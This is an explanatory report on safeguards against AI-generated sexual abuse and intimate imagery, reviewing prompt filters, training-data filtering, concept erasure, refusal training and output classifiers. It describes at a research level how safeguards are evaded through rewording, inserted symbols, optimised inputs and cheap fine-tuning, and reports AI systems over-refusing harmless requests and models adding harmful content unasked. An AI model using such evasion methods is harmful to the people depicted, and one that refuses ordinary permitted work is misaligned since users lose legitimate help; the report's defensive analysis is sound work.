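The UK has begun to create a legal route for testing. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, introduced a "technology testing defence" that would cover child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography. According to a UK Parliament memorandum on the proposal, developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail or whether their fixes work unless they can test them. The resulting law lets ministers authorise testers and attach conditions. The government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that ministers could also permit organisations to possess models that offenders have optimised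 for making abuse images, to find out what these models can do.

In November 2026, Mai and colleagues reported that the defence was not yet operational and that the United States had no comparable exemption. They recommended that authorised organisations eventually repeat the substitute tests on real material, which would show how far the existing results can be trusted.

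## Safeguards on the prompt

A hosted service has its first chance to block a particular request before the image model runs. A successful block prevents harm at generation, on any theory of when that harm begins, because the prohibited image is never created.

Blocking a prompt before generation also saves computing time. In tests reported in *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), five open-weight image models took roughly 5 to 28 seconds per image on a data-centre chip. The saving could be larger for video, where one prompt may produce hundreds of frames. In *DiffGuard*, El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) built a filter that reads only the prompt, partly because they assumed that a short text takes less time and memory to process than an image.

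The prompt may also reveal what the user wants the picture for, which the picture itself might not show. If a man writes that he wants to humiliate a colleague, a filter can block a request that would otherwise look ordinary.

### From word lists to written policies

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. It is fast, and the provider can easily see why it blocked a prompt. But it ignores context, so a ban on "blood" also blocks a prompt for a blood orange recipe card.

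A good word list can still block many risky prompts. For *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,432 risky prompts and generated two images from each with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open-weight image model. Without a filter, 79.0 percent of the prompts produced at least one risky image. A word list reduced this to 11.9 percent and a text classifier to 17.0 percent. The comparison favors the list, because the researchers wrote it for this benchmark after finding that existing lists missed too many kinds of risk. They also tested only risky prompts, so these figures don't measure how many harmless requests either filter would block.

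The two filters failed against different kinds of rewording. Invented words often got past the list, but the classifier caught many of them because the prompt as a whole still had a risky meaning. Metaphors got past the classifier more often.

An image generator's text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that guide the drawing, and prompts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. A text classifier can recognise meaning because it works on such numbers instead of spellings. A basic filter scores how close a prompt is to a banned concept, such as nudity, and blocks the prompt if the score is above a threshold. According to *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), small changes in wording can push the score just below that threshold without changing the request's meaning.

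Developers can also train a classifier on labelled prompts. Wang and colleagues trained a small one on the output of each generator's own encoder and compared it with two separate text classifiers on 10,000 prompts. It graded pornographic content correctly for 93.0 to 93.8 percent of prompts, depending on the generator, compared with about 91 and 89 percent for the separate classifiers. Its false alarm rate was 3.8 to 6.6 percent, while theirs were 8.0 and 13.1 percent. The researchers left resistance to deliberate rewording for future work.

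Even a good classifier has trouble with harmless subjects that resemble harmful ones. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, trained a simple classifier that caught 94.5 percent of unsafe terms it had not seen before. It wrongly flagged only 3.4 percent of ordinary terms, but 27.0 percent of harmless terms from subjects such as medical emergencies, combat sports and historical conflicts. A nurse making a first-aid poster might therefore be refused far more often than someone making birthday cards. The test used isolated terms, and a full sentence might give a classifier more information.

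A language model can instead compare the whole request with a written policy, so the provider can change the rules by editing the policy, without training a new classifier. *AtelierEval* (2026), a study of how well people and language models write image prompts, used GPT-5.2 as a filter on 7,200 prompts. The filter flagged two, and human reviewers judged both harmless. This suggests that such a filter would rarely bother ordinary users. The study provides little evidence of how many prohibited requests the filter would catch, since it was not designed to produce prohibited images.

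Providers can also put written rules in a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's messages to instruct a language model. The prompt might tell a chatbot to decline sexual requests about real people. When a policy filter flags a request, other software stops it, but a system prompt only makes a refusal more likely. If the chatbot misreads the instruction or follows the user's wishes instead, nothing else stops the request. A system prompt is therefore a weak safeguard by itself, although it costs almost nothing and may reduce the number of bad requests that reach the filters. It has no effect when a developer's app skips the chatbot and calls the image generator directly.

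### Photos and instructions

A service can use hash matching to compare an uploaded photo with known abuse material. A match justifies a block whatever the user asks for, even if it is only to brighten the picture. Matching does not protect a woman whose colleague uploads her ordinary holiday photo to make an abusive image of her, because the original photo is not known abuse material.

When a user submits a photo with an editing instruction, the safeguard has to assess the two together. "Add flames" is a reasonable request for a photo of an empty fireplace, but it could turn a photo of a neighbour's house into a threat.

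*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well image editors consider the picture and the instruction together. The researchers paired 660 safe and unsafe pictures with nine instructions each, for a total of 5,940 requests. Some instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness. Others asked the editor to blur sensitive content, or to add or emphasise something harmful. The editors included Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini, both older than the companies' current models.

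Gemini refused 87.1 percent of image-editing requests with harmful instructions, and OpenAI's model refused 81.6 percent. When the picture was unsafe but the instruction was neutral, they refused only 24.2 and 22.4 percent. Yang and colleagues count these low rates as a weakness but acknowledge that the right response is debatable, since brightening a violent photo may not create new harm. Both editors also refused about a fifth of requests to blur or tone down unsafe pictures, which is hard to defend.

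Sexual pictures were an exception. Across all nine instructions, Gemini allowed only 24.4 percent of edits to unsafe sexual pictures, and OpenAI's model allowed 14.8 percent. Image editors can evidently take the picture into account, at least for a subject that developers have spent years learning to detect.

The most relevant result for the holiday photo comes from a further test on 200 everyday photos. OpenAI's model refused only 0.7 percent of harmless edits, but it refused only 68.5 percent of harmful instructions. Gemini refused 3.6 percent of the harmless edits and 88.8 percent of the harmful instructions. None of the instructions specifically asked for a nude image of the person in the photo, and an editor that accepts a harmful instruction may still return a harmless picture. The researchers could see only each system's final decision, so some of the refusals may have come from output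 classifiers.

Refusal rates varied widely between instructions. OpenAI's model refused every request that used one harmful instruction but accepted a third of those that used another, although a moderation tool had given both the same risk score. Yang and colleagues suspect that particular words triggered the refusals. If so, a persistent user could reword refused requests and succeed more often than the average rate suggests.

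### When the description and the picture differ

Even a filter that understands a prompt perfectly can't see the picture that the model will generate from it. Suppose a park manager asks for a sign saying that naked running is forbidden. A language model checking the prompt would probably approve it, because the sign is meant to prevent nudity. But image models are bad at representing prohibitions, according to *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025), which uses this phrase as an example. The manager may get an explicit picture of a naked runner. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) describes earlier research on "harm amplification", in which a model adds harmful content that a seemingly safe prompt did not contain.

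The opposite error is to refuse an alarming request that would lead to an innocent picture. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked several generators for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The result would be a picture of exploding cartoon blocks. FLUX1.1 Pro and DALL-E 3 refused, while Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 accepted.

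The image model partly determines how often the picture differs from the description. Wang and colleagues gave the same set of pornographic prompts to five models. HunyuanImage 2.1 produced pornographic images for 76.9 percent of them, but a version of FLUX.2 did so for only 30.5 percent. A filter that blocked all these prompts would prevent many pornographic images on HunyuanImage 2.1, but most of the images it blocked on the FLUX.2 version would not have been pornographic. Harmless prompts sometimes led to risky images too, though at most 3.2 percent of the time in any category, and some of these may be errors by the AI model that graded the images.

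### Consent

Even a better prompt filter could not establish whether the person in a photo has consented. Suppose two men upload the same photo of a woman and ask for a nude version. One is an artist she hired to make it, and the other is a colleague acting without her consent. If they use the same words, no analysis of the photo and text can distinguish the two requests. Stating that she agreed would not help, because the colleague could make the same claim as the artist.

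A provider can avoid the question by refusing every sexual edit of a real person's photo. The filter then only has to recognise that the photo shows a real person and that the requested edit is sexual. The artist loses a legitimate use of the service, but this seems reasonable, since he can work another way and the colleague's victim can't undo the image.

The same approach would be too strict for other edits, such as the birthday card. Text-only prompts raise a related problem because a name may belong to a private person, a celebrity or a character in the user's novel.

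Caution about real people can cause a generator to refuse many harmless prompts. Cheng and colleagues tested 200 harmless prompts that touched on individual privacy. DALL-E 3 refused 7.5 percent of them through OpenAI's API but 88.0 percent through ChatGPT. The difference probably came from the checks and instructions around the image model. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals, because the researchers deliberately chose prompts that looked risky.

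### How much prompt filters catch

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared several text filters on prompts that were harder to recognise than blunt requests. One set, from online communities, hinted at sexual content. Another contained symbols that an automated search had inserted to get past safeguards. *SafeGuider* also measured false positives on about 2,000 captions of everyday photos.

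| Filter | Indirect sexual prompts missed | Prompts with inserted symbols missed | Harmless captions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.0 percent | 70.2 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Microsoft Azure | 82.0 percent | 35.3 percent | 0.15 percent |
| AWS Comprehend | 85.0 percent | 63.0 percent | 1.25 percent |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 25.0 percent | 14.7 percent | 35.1 percent |
| GuardT2I | 25.5 percent | 11.0 percent | 47.7 percent |
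| SafeGuider | 5.5 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.15 percent |

The three commercial services rarely blocked harmless captions but missed most of the indirect sexual prompts. The next two filters, both open-source, caught far more, but they also blocked a third or half of the harmless captions, which no company running a popular image service could accept. SafeGuider, the researchers' own filter, did well on both measures. Its training on other collections of reworded prompts probably gave it an advantage over general text moderators, and it may do less well on new kinds of rewording.

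Rewording a prompt seems to make a large difference to how well a text classifier works. Zhang and colleagues tested an open-source classifier, apparently the one in the table, on prompts that plainly asked for explicit pornography. Only 1.3 percent of these still produced a risky image, whereas the classifier in the table missed 25.0 percent of the indirect prompts. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured success differently.

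The figures for indirect prompts also overstate the danger, because Qi and colleagues counted every prompt that a filter let through as a miss, including the many that would not have produced a prohibited picture. When Wang and colleagues gave pornographic prompts from the same collection to five newer models, only 3 to 16 percent of the prompts produced pornographic images.

OpenAI avoided this problem in its tests of Images 2.0 by grading the images first. It generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules, and an AI grader found that 685 of the images broke them. The prompt-stage safeguards would have caught 529 of these, or 77.2 percent. These safeguards include classifiers built for image requests, so the poor results for OpenAI Moderation in the table don't apply to ChatGPT.

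In thinking mode, the prompt-stage safeguards caught only 222 of 464 prohibited images (47.8 percent), possibly because this mode had already turned many of the blatant requests into safe pictures, so the remaining ones were harder to recognise. The system card gives no over-refusal rate for either mode.

Cheng and colleagues tested five systems with 1,800 harmless prompts and 1,785 harmful ones. Systems that responded more safely to the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean the two rankings agreed perfectly). Some of these refusals came from checks on the finished image, so the result applies to whole systems and not only their prompt filters.

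### When the service rewrites the prompt

A prompt filter can also miss a problem when the service changes the prompt after checking it. DALL-E 3 added detail to prompts so routinely that Cheng and colleagues had to tell it not to in every prompt.

Suppose a teacher uses a school's image service to make a poster for the last scene of *Romeo and Juliet*. The filter checks the teacher's prompt and allows it. A language model then expands the prompt, adding Juliet's dagger and a bloodstained dress because they fit the scene. If the school bans gore, the image generator has now received a prompt that the filter would have blocked, although the teacher didn't ask for blood. If the request is about a real person, the model could add revealing clothes or a suggestive pose.

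A service can catch this by checking the rewritten prompt, but it should still check the original. The rewritten prompt describes what the picture should show, so it may leave out the user's remark that he wants to embarrass someone.

Providers can also rewrite a risky request into a safe one instead of refusing it. Cheng et al. found that rewriting reduced over-refusal but often changed what the user had asked for. That would hardly matter if the colleague asked for a nude image and got a clothed portrait, but the rewriting has to work reliably. Wang et al. tried a similar method that changes the encoder's numbers instead of the words. Among flagged prompts that would have produced unsafe images, it made the result safe in 30 to 68 percent of cases, depending on the image model, so they added another check partway through generation.

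## Safeguards trained into the model

Developers can change what an image model can draw or tends to draw. If this works, the prohibited image never exists, however the user words the request, whereas a prompt filter has to predict from the request what the model will draw. Concept filtering removes all examples of a concept from the training data before training. Concept erasure alters a model that has already learned the concept so that it no longer produces it. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down certain requests.

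Each method would affect the man with his colleague's holiday photo differently. A model trained without any nudity would have no nude bodies to imitate. After erasure, a model that could once draw a nude woman might return a clothed one. A model trained to refuse could still make the image but would usually decline. The difference between being unable to make the image and usually declining matters most for open-weight models, because their users can train them further.

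### Why removing the worst images is not enough

The makers of LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned web images, used hash matching and keywords to remove child sexual abuse material. A model trained on the remaining images may still be able to produce new abuse images, because image models can combine concepts they learned separately. For example, a model that has seen snails and bowler hats can draw a snail in a bowler hat. Creţu and colleagues explain that a model that has learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography may likewise be able to combine the two.

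US law defines child sexual abuse material as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. To keep a model from combining children with sexual content, a developer therefore has to remove at least one of them from the training data. The non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend removing depictions of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

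Removing either sexually explicit images or images of children from the training data presents difficulties. "Sexually explicit conduct" is hard to define, which makes it hard to filter reliably. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out images that an automated score marked as probably explicit, but researchers later found that the model could still produce explicit pictures. "Child" has a clearer definition, but a model trained without images of children is a poor choice for illustrating a school brochure. A team that removed all people from its training data could not get its model to draw anyone, which prevented abusive images but would also have prevented harmless ones, such as a picture of a person for a birthday card.

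The guidance on separating children from sexual content does little to protect adults. A general image model has to be able to draw adults, so a developer can remove only nudity, which also means losing life drawing and some medical illustration. How well this protects the man's colleague depends entirely on how much nudity the filter misses.

### A test of child filtering

Creţu and colleagues tested whether removing images of children from the training data would work. They first compared more than 20 ways to find those images. Some methods searched captions for words such as "toddler" or used a language model to read them. Others estimated ages from faces or used a model that can interpret images to check whether a child was present. On a set of about 10,000 pictures of people, the best caption-only method found 58.8 percent of the images with children, while the most sensitive detector,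 which used both captions and pictures, found about 94 percent.

If 7 percent of the images in a dataset of 2 billion show children, a detector that misses 6 percent of those still leaves more than 8 million in the dataset. Filtering is also slow. Filtering 34 million images took the researchers nine days on eight data-centre chips, and they rejected a slightly better detector because it would have taken an estimated 11,920 days to check the images one at a time.

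They then trained image models from scratch on two datasets, one with 2.3 million images and one with 34.3 million images that contain faces. For each dataset, they trained one model on the full set and another on the filtered version, with the same settings, so that any difference would come from the filter. The filter removed about 27 percent of the images in each dataset but left an estimated 9,800 images of children in the smaller one and 519,000 in the larger.

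The researchers used a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute target. They had filtered out children but not glasses, just as a developer following the guidance might remove children but keep adult sexual content. Paid raters judged whether each picture showed the target and how old the child looked.

| Result | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed after filtering, prepared prompts | 12 | 9 |
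| Attempts needed after filtering, automated search | 9 | 7 |
| Average apparent age, unfiltered model | 7.6 years | 7.4 years |
| Average apparent age, filtered model, prepared prompts | 15.0 years | 15.4 years |
| Average apparent age, filtered model after retraining | 11.3 years | 9.9 years |

The table gives the number of attempts needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of a little more than one in five. At ten seconds per image, the filter would delay a user by about two minutes.

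The filter had a larger effect on age. After adjusting for differences in style and quality, Creţu and colleagues found that the children in the filtered models' images looked at least six years older. The count of attempts doesn't reflect this, because an image of a 15-year-old counts as a success just as an image of a 7-year-old does. Someone who wanted an image of a young child would probably have needed more than 12 tries, so the filter may protect young children somewhat better than the count indicates, though it offers teenagers very little protection.

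Most of this protection disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary pictures of children, which took less than an hour. The model trained on the larger dataset then needed no more attempts than its unfiltered counterpart, and the model trained on the smaller dataset needed one more. The difference in apparent age shrank to about three years.

The researchers also adapted the models to draw particular children, using public photos of three child actors. Filtering made no significant difference to whether raters recognised the child or saw the glasses. The test was small, with five raters from the research team, but its result matters most for the holiday photo. A filter can limit what a model learns about people in general, but a user with a photo of the victim can supply what is missing.

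To test whether a perfect detector would have solved the problem, the researchers used a character the model could not have seen, Sprigatito, a green cat from the Pokémon games released after the model's training. No prompt they tried produced it. After they trained the model further on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. Perfect filtering may therefore work well against people who can only type prompts, but it did not prevent the model from learning the concept later.

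### Side effects and the limits of the glasses test

Filtering out children also changed how the models drew other things. The filtered model trained on the larger dataset had more trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures in that dataset had contained children. Both filtered models made mothers look older. The model trained on the larger dataset also drew women and mothers more often as paintings or in other unrealistic styles. A standard measure of image quality changed significantly in only two cases, so a developer who relied on it could easily have missed these problems.

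False alarms by the detector explained only some of the damage. When the researchers switched to detectors that removed fewer pictures by mistake, the model trained on the larger dataset no longer made mothers look older. But the model trained on the smaller dataset got worse at drawing playgrounds, which it had previously drawn well.

The glasses test is direct evidence that the filter failed, since the filtered models could still draw children. It also shows that a model can combine a mostly removed concept with one that remains. We cannot infer from it how many attempts a user would need to produce abuse imagery. The test pictures showed faces and clothed people, and the researchers did not test body poses or images without faces. Even if the filter had blocked every picture of a child with glasses, this would have been weak evidence that it could block abuse imagery, because an offender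 might be satisfied with a picture that the test did not cover.

The models were also small by commercial standards. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work less well on larger datasets, because more images of children would remain after filtering and the resulting models would be better at combining concepts. Their results suggest this, but two datasets are too few to establish a trend. They also tested filtering alone, whereas a hosted service would normally have other checks.

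### Erasing a concept after training

*VisualErase* (2026) notes that exhaustively filtering web-scale data is still difficult, which is one reason to edit a model that has already learned an unwanted concept. Editing also takes much less compute than training a new model.

Most image generators start with random noise and turn it into a picture over many steps. The prompt influences each step. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, define erasure in terms of these steps. Let u(x, t, c) be the unfinished picture that a model produces next, if it has picture x at step t and the prompt is c. The researchers keep a copy of the original model and train a new one so that

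u_new(x, t, unsafe prompt) ≈ u_original(x, t, safe prompt).

If a user asks for a nude person, for example, the new model should take the step that the original would have taken for a clothed one. For prompts that have nothing to do with the erased concept, the two models should behave alike:

u_new(x, t, other prompt) ≈ u_original(x, t, other prompt).

A request for a snowy summit should then produce much the same picture as before.

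Some earlier methods train the new model on unfinished pictures from the original model. But once the new model takes a different step from the original, it reaches unfinished pictures unlike those it trained on, and its errors can grow from there. Zheng and colleagues instead have the new model generate pictures and correct it on the unfinished ones it produces along the way. They report that this suppresses unsafe content more reliably on two generators, including when users reword their prompts.

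These formulas don't require the model to lose the ability to generate a nude person. They only require it to generate something else when a prompt asks for one. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call this avoidance and distinguish it from removal, where the model becomes unlikely to produce the concept under any circumstances. They used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to make the model produce them again.

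| Erasure method | Concept returned, plain prompt | Concept returned, optimised input | Concept returned, picture begun by original model | Unrelated concepts drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 percent | 71.2 percent | 62.1 percent | 75.0 percent |
| ESD-x | 3.6 percent | 65.9 percent | 54.8 percent | 71.3 percent |
| RECE | 4.0 percent | 58.2 percent | 45.4 percent | 71.7 percent |
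| ESD-u | 1.0 percent | 31.8 percent | 36.9 percent | 70.4 percent |
| STEREO | 0.0 percent | 6.3 percent | 21.2 percent | 52.8 percent |
| Task Vector | 2.2 percent | 6.2 percent | 6.1 percent | 60.4 percent |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 percent | 0.6 percent | 3.2 percent | 52.2 percent |

All seven methods for erasing a concept from a model appeared to work when tested only with plain prompts. But when the researchers used an automated search to optimise the input, the model edited with UCE, which changes the part that connects words to visual features, produced the erased concept 71.2 percent of the time. The model trained with gradient ascent, which directly makes the concept less likely, almost never produced it. However, this method damaged the model's other abilities the most, leaving it able to draw unrelated concepts correctly only 52.2 percent of the time.

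In a test closer to photo editing, Lu and colleagues gave the models a picture with a part missing and asked them to fill it in. The Task Vector model, which had resisted the optimised inputs, still completed recognisable versions of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. A model can therefore reproduce a concept from part of a picture even if it avoids that concept when prompted for it. None of these tests involved nudity, so the percentages may not carry over to intimate images. Still, the developer of an editing service should test erasure with uploaded photos as well as text.

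### Why complete erasure damages other concepts

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, offer a mathematical account of the trade-off between erasing a concept and preserving others. They change only the text encoder and leave the image generator alone. Let R be the probability that a prompt of some kind leads to the unwanted concept. Then

R(unsafe prompts) ≤ R(safe prompts) + D.

D measures how well a classifier could tell the encoded unsafe prompts from the encoded safe ones. Each classifier flags some share of each group, and D is the largest difference between the two shares that any classifier of a suitable kind can achieve. If D is zero, the generator receives no information that distinguishes the two groups, so an unsafe prompt is no more likely to produce the concept than a safe one.

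A developer can reduce D by making the encoded prompts more alike. But a prompt for a nude person shares much of its meaning with a prompt for a swimmer, and too strong a change may damage both. If the developer preserves the swimmer prompt too strictly, some unsafe prompts may keep enough of their original meaning to produce unsafe output.

The formula also applies only to the range of prompts used to measure D, so a prompt with very different wording may fall outside it. This matters because *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) notes that related prompts in different words can bring back concepts that other methods have erased. Farashah and colleagues report that their method resists such attacks better than the alternatives they tested, but the image generator behind the encoder is unchanged and can still produce the concept.

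Some erasure results may look better than they are because of how researchers score them. Researchers commonly run a nudity detector on the pictures and count as safe any picture it doesn't flag. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) found in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that such detectors often fail to flag meaningless noise. A method that ruined every picture of a person could therefore get an excellent safety score. Their scoring system has separate categories for safe pictures, partly or fully unsafe ones, and pictures unrelated to the prompt.

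### Training a model to refuse

Developers usually train a chatbot to refuse by showing it suitable refusals or rewarding it for them. This changes the model's responses but leaves most of its knowledge in place. An image generator that works with a language model can learn similar behaviour. OpenAI's thinking mode, for example, responds to some prohibited requests with safe pictures.

Refusal training has an advantage over filtering the training data because the response can depend on the conversation. A chatbot can explain the signs of an overdose to a worried parent but refuse to discuss doses with someone who has just threatened a relative. If the developer had removed everything about overdoses from the training data, the parent would get no help either. But a refusal also depends on how the model interprets the request, so a user may get a different answer by rewording it.

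Because the knowledge remains in the model, further training can quickly bring it back into use. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a few hundred training steps can undo refusal training, and that the computing costs almost nothing. The same is true of unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished text model much as concept erasure does from an image model.

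Further training can disable a safeguard by accident. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested circuit breaking, a safeguard added after the main training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. When they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text, the safeguard quickly stopped working. A company might therefore disable the safeguard just by adapting such a model to its own documents.

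Filtering harmful text out of the training data can interfere with training the model to refuse harmful requests. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes earlier findings that models exposed to less undesired content can be harder to train to refuse correctly. One possible reason is that a model needs some familiarity with abuse to recognise it. A chatbot trained without any examples of threats, for instance, might help someone write one without identifying it as a threat.

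### Filtering dangerous knowledge from text

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies such as rudeness. A language model can learn rudeness from countless ordinary conversations, but it probably needs specific documents to learn how a particular virus behaves. If a developer removes those documents, the model can't easily infer the facts from the rest of its training data.

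To test this, they trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on filtered and unfiltered text. The filter was meant to remove biology that could be relevant to weapons. A list of keywords selected suspicious documents, and in some versions a classifier then decided which of these to keep. The strictest version removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering with both the keyword list and the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

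The researchers measured the models' knowledge with questions that served as a harmless substitute for dangerous information. They discarded many of the original multiple-choice questions because a model could guess the answers. Choosing the longest answer was right 46 percent of the time. On a harder version, in which the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did about as well as chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

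The filtered models resisted further training on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). This was more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Unlike circuit breaking, filtering also survived further training on Wikipedia text.

Filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, and did well on the questions when the researchers included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination withstood both further training and a supplied passage. An uploaded photo creates much the same problem for an image model.

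Filtering also looks less durable when measured by the cost of reversing it. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the safeguard in O'Brien's models for less than $100 of computing. They ran a similar test on models trained on protein sequences that excluded viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins, and the effect was larger in bigger models. But further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for no more than about $80, even for the largest model.

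For text about weapons, finding training data may be more expensive than the training itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the dataset and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, even though these were only a harmless substitute. Someone who wants a model to draw nude people or children doesn't face this obstacle, because ordinary pictures of both are easy to find. This may be the main reason filtering looks more promising against biological weapons than against intimate images.

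### Suppressing knowledge during training

Some newer methods do more than leave documents out of the training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless example of knowledge a developer might want to suppress. They removed medical documents from the ordinary training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step in the opposite direction on some of those documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text.

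The researchers then measured how much medical text it took to train each model to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, a model with ordinary filtering needed 0.10 million tokens, while the suppressed model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The advantage was only about threefold for the smallest model, so the method may become more useful as models grow. The suppressed model also did somewhat worse on biology questions than the filtered one, though the damage to general knowledge was small.

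Even after a twentyfold increase, the training an adversary needs is small compared with the developer's. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 20 billion tokens for the largest. An adversary needs 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01 percent of that. Creţu and colleagues want altering an open-weight model to take about as much effort as training a new one, and by that standard this safeguard is still very far from secure.

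The result also depends on what counts as recovery. Even after the suppressed model could predict medical text as well as the unfiltered one, it still did worse on medical questions than an ordinarily filtered model given the same further training. Getting reliable medical answers might therefore take more training than the headline figure suggests. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with questions rather than text prediction, which may help explain why filtering seemed so much more durable in their study.

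### The value of extra effort

Developers can reply that a safeguard is worth having even if determined users can defeat it, and this seems right for many users. A teenager who gives up after three refusals is unlikely to retrain an image model, even if the computing costs less than a cinema ticket. If the model he finds can't generate nude people, he may never make a nude picture of his classmate, and no later safeguard would be needed.

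*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) makes a similar argument about open-weight video models, a few of which have become the main tools for making realistic non-consensual intimate videos. It acknowledges that no defence is perfect, but argues that the choices of developers and of the sites that distribute models will substantially affect how easy such videos are to make. Retraining a model to make them takes little effort, but users can skip that step if the developer releases a capable model without filtering its data or adding any safeguard.

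The reply is weaker when one person's effort can serve many others. Once someone has retrained an open-weight model, anyone who finds the altered copy can use it without technical skill. Creţu and colleagues also describe web services that adapt a model to a particular person in one click. The teenager might then need only a search engine to find one. How much the original safeguard still protects him and his classmate depends mostly on how easy those copies and services are to find.

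Requiring extra effort from users can be more useful in a hosted service, because they can't download the weights and have to keep making requests that the provider can see. But 12 tries would give a provider that relied on child filtering alone only about two minutes to notice what was happening.

A developer should also weigh how much a safeguard hinders offenders against how it affects everyone else. Refusal training can make a model refuse people with good reasons to ask, and the stronger forms of concept erasure made a model much worse at drawing things unrelated to the erased concept. A filter that makes mothers look older may be justified if it greatly reduces abuse imagery, but it is much harder to justify if it delays an offender by two minutes.

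## Checking the output before it is shown

A hosted service has another chance to prevent harm at generation after the image model has produced a picture. If an output classifier blocks the picture, the man with the holiday photo can't see, save or send it.

### From a picture to a score

A typical image classifier converts the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and then turns the embedding into a score for each category. In an example from Hive, which sells moderation software, an abuse image scores 0.98 for child sexual abuse material, 0.01 for pornography and 0.01 for everything else.

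These scores measure the classifier's confidence, not the severity of the content. In OpenAI's developer guide to its moderation models, a still from a war film scores more than 0.8 for violence, which means the classifier is fairly sure the picture shows violence. A service for film students would probably allow the still, while one for primary schools might not. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies. It also warns that developers may need to recalibrate policies based on the scores when it updates the model, because the same picture could then get a different score.

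Developers also have to know which categories a classifier covers. OpenAI's general moderation model checks only text for sexual content involving minors. If a developer submits only an image, the model returns a score of 0 for that category, which looks the same as a finding that the image is safe. Approved organisations can use a separate OpenAI classifier to check images for this content.

A reasoning model can do this work more flexibly. OpenAI trained the monitor in Images 2.5 to reason about the company's content policies and the intent behind a prompt, so it can interpret a picture in light of the request. But reasoning takes a lot of computing. OpenAI said when it introduced gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety model for other developers, that safety reasoning had used up to 16 percent of all computing in some of its launches.

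### Choosing a threshold

In September 2026, people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of 3 billion images is prohibited, and that a classifier blocks 95 percent of these but also wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It would block 285,000 of the 300,000 prohibited images and miss 15,000, while also blocking about 3 million harmless images.

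Let p be the share of images that are prohibited, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The share of blocked images that really are prohibited is then

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

In the example, 8.7 percent of the classifier's blocks are correct. For half of them to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless images. A good prompt filter lowers this share because it stops prohibited images before the classifier can catch them. If the filter had stopped three quarters of them, the classifier would miss only 3,750, but just 2.3 percent of its blocks would be correct. A low share of correct blocks therefore does not by itself show that a classifier is bad.

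The provider can move the threshold in either direction. The rates below are again assumptions.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Prohibited images missed per week | Harmless images blocked per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 percent | 0.01 percent | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| Middle | 95 percent | 0.1 percent | 15,000 | 3 million |
| Strict | 99 percent | 1 percent | 3,000 | 30 million |

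Moving from the lenient threshold to the middle one blocks 60 more harmless images for each additional prohibited image it stops, and moving from the middle one to the strict one blocks 2,250. Preventing one sexual image of a colleague seems worth making 60 people try again with their birthday cards. Whether it is worth inconveniencing 2,250 people is less clear, though still arguable for the worst images.

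The right threshold also depends on whether a later measure can make up for an image the check misses. A provider can set a fairly lenient threshold for fake flood photos, but it has reason to block sexual images of real people at a lower score.

### What the finished picture reveals

A user may get past a prompt filter with a metaphor or an invented word, but the output classifier can still catch the picture if it is plainly a nude. It can also catch the image model's mistakes, such as the naked runner on the park manager's sign, which nobody could have predicted by analyzing the manager's intentions.

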